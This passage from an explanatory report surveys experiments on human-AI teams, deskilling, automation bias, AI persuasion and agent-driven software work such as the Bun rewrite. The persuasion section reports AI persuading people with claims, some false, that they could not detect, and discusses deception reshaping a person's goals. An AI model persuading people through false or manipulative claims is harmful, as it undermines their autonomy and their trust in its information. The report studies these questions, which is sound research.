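| 73% | 13.5% of errors | 2.7% of errors |
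| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | 99% |

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their 2024 analysis show that whether people improve an AI's results depends on more than the AI's accuracy. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they made its results worse. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Only the people classifying birds could tell well enough when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

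The formula assumes that she corrects every error she notices. If she corrects only 80% of them, she has to notice more than 56% of the errors made by a 90% accurate AI, instead of 45%.

The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If leaving an AI error in place does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, a person checking a 99% accurate AI helps as long as she corrects about half of its errors. This is a good reason to keep people checking for rare disasters, provided they catch them.

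### Doctors and diagnosis

Several randomised trials in medicine have also tested AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

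*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, tried to improve how clinicians and AI work together. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those who used traditional resources averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 90%.

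Clinicians gained more than in Goh's trial, perhaps because the summary helped them use the AI's knowledge, but the two trials also used different AI systems. The difference between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that clinicians made the AI's diagnoses worse, but it gives no evidence that they improved them.

Choosing a treatment could leave more room for a doctor's judgement than diagnosing a disease. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients described in writing. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026), a comparison of AI systems as sources of medical second opinions, reports that the assisted physicians again did not clearly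 beat GPT-4 alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians each judged 16 skin cases with a language model's help. They weren't told that some of its answers or citations were incorrect. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the AI when they shouldn't have. This false reliance lowers the catch rate in the override formula, so a physician can get more cases right with AI while becoming less useful as a check on it.

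### Forecasting and stock control

Forecasters give a probability that an event will happen. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each forecast, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price reflects their combined forecast. The market price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The AI scored 0.075 when it could see the price, and the best earlier language-model system scored 0.109 with the same access. This shows that AI can improve on a crowd's forecast. Showing that the crowd improves on the AI's forecast would require comparing the AI's scores with and without the price.

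*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a smaller study, assigned 78 people to 26 teams, 14 of which could use a language model. Its main conclusion is that the skills people bring matter more than how well their model scores on tests. However, no team consisted of AI alone, so even highly skilled people using the model might have forecast less accurately than it would have alone.

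In business forecasting, full automation is a realistic alternative to human involvement. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports on a large field experiment in which retailers forecast demand with different amounts of human involvement. Automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period. This fits poorly with the common view that people are most useful when conditions are uncertain.

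Human-AI teams showed their clearest gain in deciding how much stock to order. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula first recommended an order. A person made the final decision in one arm, and a language model did in another. In the third, the team arm, the model revised the recommendation before a person made the final decision. The teams scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two arms. Chance would rarely produce a gain that large (*p* = 0.0001), but the experiment used only three sequences of demand, so the result might not hold for other products.

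### Directing AI in software

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested programming tasks designed to require both a person and an AI. They recruited 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to code, and gave each person two tasks with AI help and two without. Participants solved 31.1% of the tasks with AI help and 18.9% without it. The model Claude Sonnet 4 solved 0.67% working alone.

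Luo and colleagues kept only task types that leading models almost always failed, which makes the gap between the teams and the AI much less impressive. The tasks had vague requirements, information in diagrams, or old code without explanation. The experiment shows that synergy is possible on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are. Luo and colleagues also point out that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, so newer models may solve some of these tasks alone.

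Even where people were necessary, some of the strategy came from the AI. About half of the participating programmers said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it suggested.

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) gave people a more clearly defined role. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. Across 20 experiments with 737 participants, GPT-5 wrote code to draw an animal that resembled a reference picture. In each of 15 rounds, an instructor looked at the latest drawing and said what to change, and a selector decided whether to keep the new version or go back to the previous one.

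People filled both roles in some runs, and GPT-5 filled both in others. A separate group of people rated the first-round drawings from the two arrangements about equally. After that, the drawings that people directed improved, averaging about 2.7 in the last three rounds, while those that GPT-5 directed got worse, averaging about 1.7.

In the mixed teams, when people gave instructions and GPT-5 chose between versions, the average was 2.88, about as good as when people did both. When GPT-5 gave instructions and people chose, the average was 2.27. In this task, people contributed more by saying what should change than by choosing between versions. Many workplaces use the weaker arrangement, in which AI proposes and a person approves.

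This is the best experimental support for having people direct AI, though drawing cartoon animals is very different from running a business. People's advantage also depended on which model they were compared with. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave the instructions and made the choices, its drawings averaged 2.25, which closed more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people. Gemini 3 Pro's drawings averaged 1.81, which closed much less of it.

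Human raters preferred the drawings that people had directed, but GPT-5's judgments showed little difference between the two sets. If a product is meant to please people, a person may be better than the AI at spotting what still looks wrong.

### Why the biology trial answers another question

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together resembled part of the process of making a virus.

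Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this could also have been chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

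This trial tested augmentation, because it compared novices who had AI with novices who didn't. It had no AI-alone arm, and a language model without a robot could not have grown the cells, so the disappointing result doesn't mean that people added nothing to AI. The novices did the physical work, but one who simply followed the model's instructions would resemble the courier who delivers a contract without deciding its terms.

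### Private information, selective review and better interfaces

People can help a more accurate AI if they know something it doesn't, or perhaps if they have a different objective or understanding of the world. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) stresses the need to identify such an advantage instead of assuming that every combination has one. The two sides also need to make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the rest of the group's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows.

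Many experiments give the person and the AI the same information, which removes the advantage a person has from knowing things the AI doesn't. In Goh's diagnostic trial, physicians and GPT-4 read the same written cases. In a clinic, someone first has to ask the right questions, examine the patient and decide what to write down, so the score for "AI alone" includes some work that people did before the experiment began. An accountant who knows that a client is about to sell his business has a similar advantage until she tells the AI, though clients may still tell her first.

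A person can also spoil fewer correct answers by reviewing fewer of them. Suppose an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a warning system flags 50 cases that include eight of its ten errors. A person who reviews only those 50 and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers spoils about two, so she improves the result if she corrects at least three of the eight errors. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases with the same rate of false overrides, she would spoil about 50 correct answers and make the result worse even if she corrected all ten errors.

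It is hard to know which cases to send to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested this on 3,957 judgements from eight sets of safety-related tasks. AI alone was right in 65.3% of cases. In another 12.7%, the AI was wrong but groups of people working without it were right, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. None of the methods in the study achieved this gain consistently. People who had AI assistance also corrected fewer of the AI's errors than those without it, perhaps because they no longer judged each case independently.

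That study also weakens the argument that a second AI could always replace the human reviewer. In one set of comparisons, pairing a model with people had more potential to improve results than pairing it with another model. People had useful knowledge that the models lacked, but the researchers had not found a dependable way to use it.

Better interfaces might help, though more explanation is not always better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the AI's advice greatly affected how well physicians diagnosed radiology cases, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses gave a significant improvement over no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but their earlier analysis found no such effect.

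Dividing the work looks more promising because the person doesn't have to second-guess every answer. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better relative to both baselines when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. The result is consistent with the drawing experiments, where people did best as instructors and could leave the selection to AI.

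### What short experiments leave open

Experiments usually reach journals after the models they tested have been replaced. Goh's trials used GPT-4, and the biology trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Older results probably overstate how much people who check finished answers would add today. A reviewer who overrides 5% of correct answers might improve a 90% accurate model's results but, with the same skill, worsen those of its 99% accurate successor.

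Short experiments may also understate what people could contribute. Participants often have only a few hours with an unfamiliar system and may never learn which of their overrides were mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need the chance to learn for teams to do better than either member alone. An accountant who sees the same AI fail every January could learn to check that month more carefully, but a one-day experiment would miss this. Testing for such learning would require following people and AI through months of work, with an AI-alone arm throughout and a new comparison whenever the model changed.

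In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal and decided what counted as a good result. They could measure whether a person helped reach that goal, but not whether she would have chosen a better one. If an experiment scored the supermarket manager only on cost, her decision to keep buying from a struggling small farm would count as a false override.

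## Experiments on skill, judgement and the sense of control

A person who can correct an AI's mistakes today may get worse at doing so by working with the AI every day. She may stop practising the skills she needs to check its work, get used to accepting its advice, or let it change what she wants. If she still feels in control, she may not notice these changes.

To measure lost skill, researchers have some people work with AI and others without it, then give both groups the same test without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI reliably improves people's work while they have it. But the largest datasets on AI use, which contain millions of records, mostly don't measure what people learn, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

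### Learning a new skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. Half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks, although the paper reports a gap of 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

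Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
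| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who asked for explanations scored much higher and took a few minutes longer. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning, but not that explanations would have prevented the loss.

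A larger experiment found a similar pattern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 11 fraction problems, either with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers or without AI. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but it had probably screened out more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group.

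Most of the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost as many as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, so differences in initial skill probably don't explain the whole gap. But the pretest had only three easy questions, which would not reveal much about motivation.

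If people ask for answers because it's easy, making it slightly harder might help them keep practising. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when access cost them less, and that those who requested it did worse after losing access. This supports adding a small cost or delay before the AI answers, but again people chose whether to ask.

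AI agents leave even less of the work to the user than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically or pasted in the task description as a prompt tended to show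 poorer understanding.

Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts', but they understood their code less well. An employer could not have told from the finished game alone who could supervise the agent.

Preparing for a test that prohibits AI may protect skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who appeared, from their records, to be replacing practice with AI improved more slowly. This pattern was absent among users on the rosters for two major contests that prohibit AI. The prospect of an AI-free contest may have kept them practising, or the contests may have selected people who would have practised anyway.

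### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

These experiments mostly tested people who were still learning. A study in Poland tested whether experts lose a skill they already have. During a colonoscopy, endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they work. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from the three months afterwards.

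This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

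A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% once AI was removed, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no better than their rate before AI.

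The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and it doesn't rule out a serious loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were using AI on other patients during the same months and may have looked less carefully on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

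Even a real loss might be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If AI adds 8 points whenever it is on and costs 6 points whenever it is off, doctors find more adenomas overall as long as they use it in more than

6 / (6 + 8) ≈ 43%

of procedures. The two figures come from different countries, and the gain would be smaller if the unaided doctors in those trials had already lost some skill.

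### Which skills matter for directing AI

People can direct AI without keeping every skill it replaces. Shen and Tamkin argue that a programmer who oversees AI needs to debug code, read it and understand the concepts behind it, but that remembering exact syntax matters less. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz for a similar reason.

An accountant who can no longer add long columns in her head loses little if she still notices when a total is ten times too large. But if she can no longer recognise a suspicious expense, she cannot usefully check the AI's work. If the AI gets 90% of entries right and she wrongly overrides 5% of those, she has to correct more than 45% of its errors to improve the accounts. If lack of practice reduced the share of errors she corrects from 50% to 40%, she would do more harm than good.

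Checking is often tedious, so the fraction experiment matters for direction mainly if AI also made people less willing to persist. In the first version, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the better-controlled version, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The endoscopists' skill matters more, because someone has to find the growths the AI misses or take over when it fails. Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, and it should focus on recognising errors and handling failures. None of these studies randomly assigned working professionals to such practice, so this recommendation is based on how people learn rather than on a direct test.

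### Accepting wrong advice

A person can keep her skill and still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. An accountant makes an error of commission if she accepts the AI's wrong label for an expense, and an error of omission if she misses a fraud because the AI didn't flag it.

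Researchers measure errors of commission by knowingly giving people wrong advice. The clearest experiments also record each person's judgement before the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so the advice left them with nine more wrong answers on this question.

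Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments. That total includes cases where the AI was right, so the 7% figure understates how often experts give in when the AI is wrong. Time pressure didn't make experts give in more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice. An employer who trains staff to distrust AI might therefore find that they follow incorrect advice less often but reject correct advice more often.

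The strength of the effect depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine paid online workers to make decisions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The pathology result shows that experts can show the bias too, but experiments with online workers probably overstate it for professionals who care about the outcome.

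*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Together with the logic-puzzle results, this suggests that AI tools should make it slightly harder to ask for an answer and as easy as possible to overrule one. Many products instead require one click to accept a suggestion and several to edit it.

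*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But deciding first can lower performance when the AI is better than the person. In the trial of clinicians working with a customised GPT system, those who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower on average than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

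Explanations help people learn more reliably than they protect them from wrong advice. A fluent explanation can increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. An accountant can quickly check an explanation that points to a particular invoice, but one that refers to "unusual spending patterns" gives her nothing to check.

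### Persuasion and the origin of goals

An AI could also influence the goals themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a conversation could change someone's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

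The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a further experiment, AI was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

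AI apparently won by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. Participants could hardly tell which claims were true. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

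Suppose the supermarket manager's AI persuades her to put low cost ahead of paying small farms on time. The new goal can still be her own if the AI's facts were true. But if its argument depended on false claims she couldn't detect, her sincere agreement is poor evidence that the goal is hers. By John Christman's standard, the goal would not be hers if the AI deceived her deliberately and she would have resisted had she noticed.

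The experiments do not show that ordinary work assistants change people's goals this way, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. However, most of those conversations lasted about 15 minutes, whereas the manager would talk to her AI every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

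Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage. With replies of about 55 words and a delay of around 90 seconds, it was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it for two four-hour sessions. Length and delay were changed together, so the effect of the delay alone is unclear from this experiment. The slower AI could still change people's minds. The AI's advantage over humans was smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Research cited in the paper found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so a notice on the manager's screen would probably not be enough.

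### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing or controlling an event the "sense of agency". The simplest way to measure it is to ask people. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they worked with AI, they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. Such answers depend on memory and on how people interpret the question, so psychologists have looked for a less direct measure.

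Intentional binding is the best-known indirect measure of the sense of control. In a 2002 experiment by Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras, people pressed a key and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They watched a fast-moving clock hand and reported its position at each event. They judged the key press to be later, and the tone earlier, than when either occurred alone, so the two seemed closer together in time. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made their finger twitch involuntarily, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. Some later experiments ask people to estimate the gap instead. If someone judges a gap of 250 milliseconds to be 190, the binding is 60 milliseconds.

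Psychologists dispute what intentional binding measures. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues had people watch a virtual hand press a button while they did nothing. Binding was about as strong as when they pressed the button themselves, which suggests that it may reflect a belief that one event caused another rather than a feeling of having acted. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich had earlier found no correlation between binding and people's own ratings of control. A change in binding is therefore weak evidence about agency unless other measures agree with it.

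With that caution, the results of experiments on automation are fairly consistent. Bruno Berberian and colleagues found in 2012 that binding weakened as automation took over more control of a simulated aircraft. In the same year, David Coyle and colleagues tested software that helped people move a mouse pointer to its target. Binding stayed largely intact with mild help but weakened with stronger help. Both experiments used much simpler systems than current AI agents. The method also depends on short gaps between an action and its effect, so it can't measure a manager's sense of control over an agent that has worked overnight.

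Brain-computer interfaces allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure how closely a movement follows the user's brain signals. In a 2015 experiment by Nathan Evans and colleagues, people used brain signals to control movement on a screen and then rated how much control they felt. They generally felt less control when the computer changed the movement. But when the change corrected a badly controlled movement, they could feel more in control, even though the result followed their brain signals less closely. People seem to judge their control partly by whether they got what they wanted. The feeling also partly reflects actual control. Emilie Caspar and colleagues found in 2021 that people who had less control over a robotic hand through such an interface also felt less agency. But a device that predicts well what its user wants could make her feel responsible for movements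 she hardly directed.

The same could happen to a manager who approves purchases without reading them. Each order goes out as soon as she clicks, so she may feel that she is deciding, even though she would have clicked whatever the screen showed. A manager who sets a clear policy and checks a sample might feel more distant from each purchase but have more control over it.

People sometimes notice what they have lost. The students who used the coding agent reported understanding their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. *Trusting the Tool* describes other research in which people who had fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

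Milder assistance and more accurate control both seem to preserve users' sense of agency, but a designer could also raise it by adding an approval button that has no effect. Checking whether users catch planted mistakes is a better test of their control than asking how much control they feel.

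## Records of people working with AI in chess, software and research

Unlike most experiments, records of real activity cover years and include people who choose their own tools and methods. But few of these records show what the AI would have achieved alone. Chess is the main exception, because people, machines and mixed teams have all played under the same rules.

### Centaur chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a six-game match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player had a computer. Each had an hour per game and could consult a chess engine, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, and in some games a database of past games.

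Kasparov and Topalov drew their match with computers 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without them. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, but the explanation fits the model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which a person with a rare skill loses an advantage when a machine takes over that skill.

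People call a chess team of humans and computers a centaur. In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. The chess supercomputer Hydra took part, as did several grandmasters working with computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once.

Chess ratings show how weak they were without help. The usual formula for a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

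E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Cramton, the stronger of the two, had a rating of 1,685. Against a grandmaster rated 2,500, he could expect to score about one point in 110 games. He and Stephen won by directing their engines well, having them search critical positions very deeply and comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

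Freestyle chess is the best-known evidence for having people manage AI, but the advantage of human-engine teams did not last. The economist Tyler Cowen used it as a model for future jobs in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, and that November he asked whether a turning point was near. In a 2014 freestyle event, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable*, centaurs (people playing with engines) won 53 games and engines alone won 42. Those totals leave out draws and don't show how many of each kind entered, so they are only weak evidence that people still helped.

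In December 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and had then beaten Stockfish, a leading engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero had studied no human games and had no human partner. Human help during games probably stopped improving results at the highest level between about 2014 and the end of that decade, though the tournament results don't show exactly when. If so, people remained useful for roughly fifteen to twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match.

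In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Nearly all games between the best players now end in draws, which makes it harder to tell when, or whether, people stopped improving on the engines' play. The people may add nothing, or they may sometimes find a better move, but a well-played game ends in a draw anyway.

An economy differs from chess in ways that could keep people useful for longer. Chess has fixed rules and a single goal, and an engine can learn from millions of games whose results are certain. An accountant, unlike a chess engine, has to find out what her clients want, and they want different things, change their minds and often don't tell her everything.

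But an employer might also drop people sooner than freestyle chess players dropped out. Those players could keep taking part as long as they enjoyed it, even if they improved the result only slightly. A firm would stop paying for such help once it cost more than it was worth. Professional chess players still earn a living because spectators want to watch people compete and tournaments ban engines, but few customers care whether a person prepares their tax returns.

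### One engineer and 64 agents

Software is now the area where people direct the most AI agents. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had memory errors of a kind that Rust automatically prevents in most code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's account of the project is an employee's report on his company's AI.

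Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite took 11 days from start to merge. The original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI would have cost around $165,000.

Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and he read over the resulting guide. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

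About 50 automated workflows did the rest, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time. Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work, so he had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

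One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform. Those tests make more than a million checks.

The programmer Jiacai Liu (2026) objects that no person has read the whole codebase, and that tests check only behaviour somebody thought to test. The new version added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at an assumed 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, and would cancel most of the time saved.

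Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke afterward. In one case, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left an instruction inside it out of the public version. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. The AI reviewers and the tests had missed both mistakes.

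His team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) found files from the Rust version inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices. The translation therefore seems to work in practice, even though nobody has read all of it.

Sumner kept a good deal of agency over the project. He chose the goal, understood the original program, and could have refused to merge the result and kept the old version. He also says that his team would never have spent a year on the translation, so without the agents it would not have happened. Anthropic reports that its individual developers migrated ten code packages within a month, which suggests that Bun was not unique, though this too is the company's own account.

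Most projects would be harder to direct this way. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely argues that a team needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. The test suite matters most for the human role, because it let one person judge work he couldn't read. An accountant doesn't have a million automatic checks for whether a client's expenses are reasonable.

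### When people cannot review all the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the ordinary work of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year.

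The company reached the target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply divided the same work into smaller pieces. The company placed no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, which gained much more from AI than old ones. He et al. therefore treat the results as close to the best case.

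AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

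The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, and reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with comments from people fell from 39% to 21%, and people more often approved changes without commenting.

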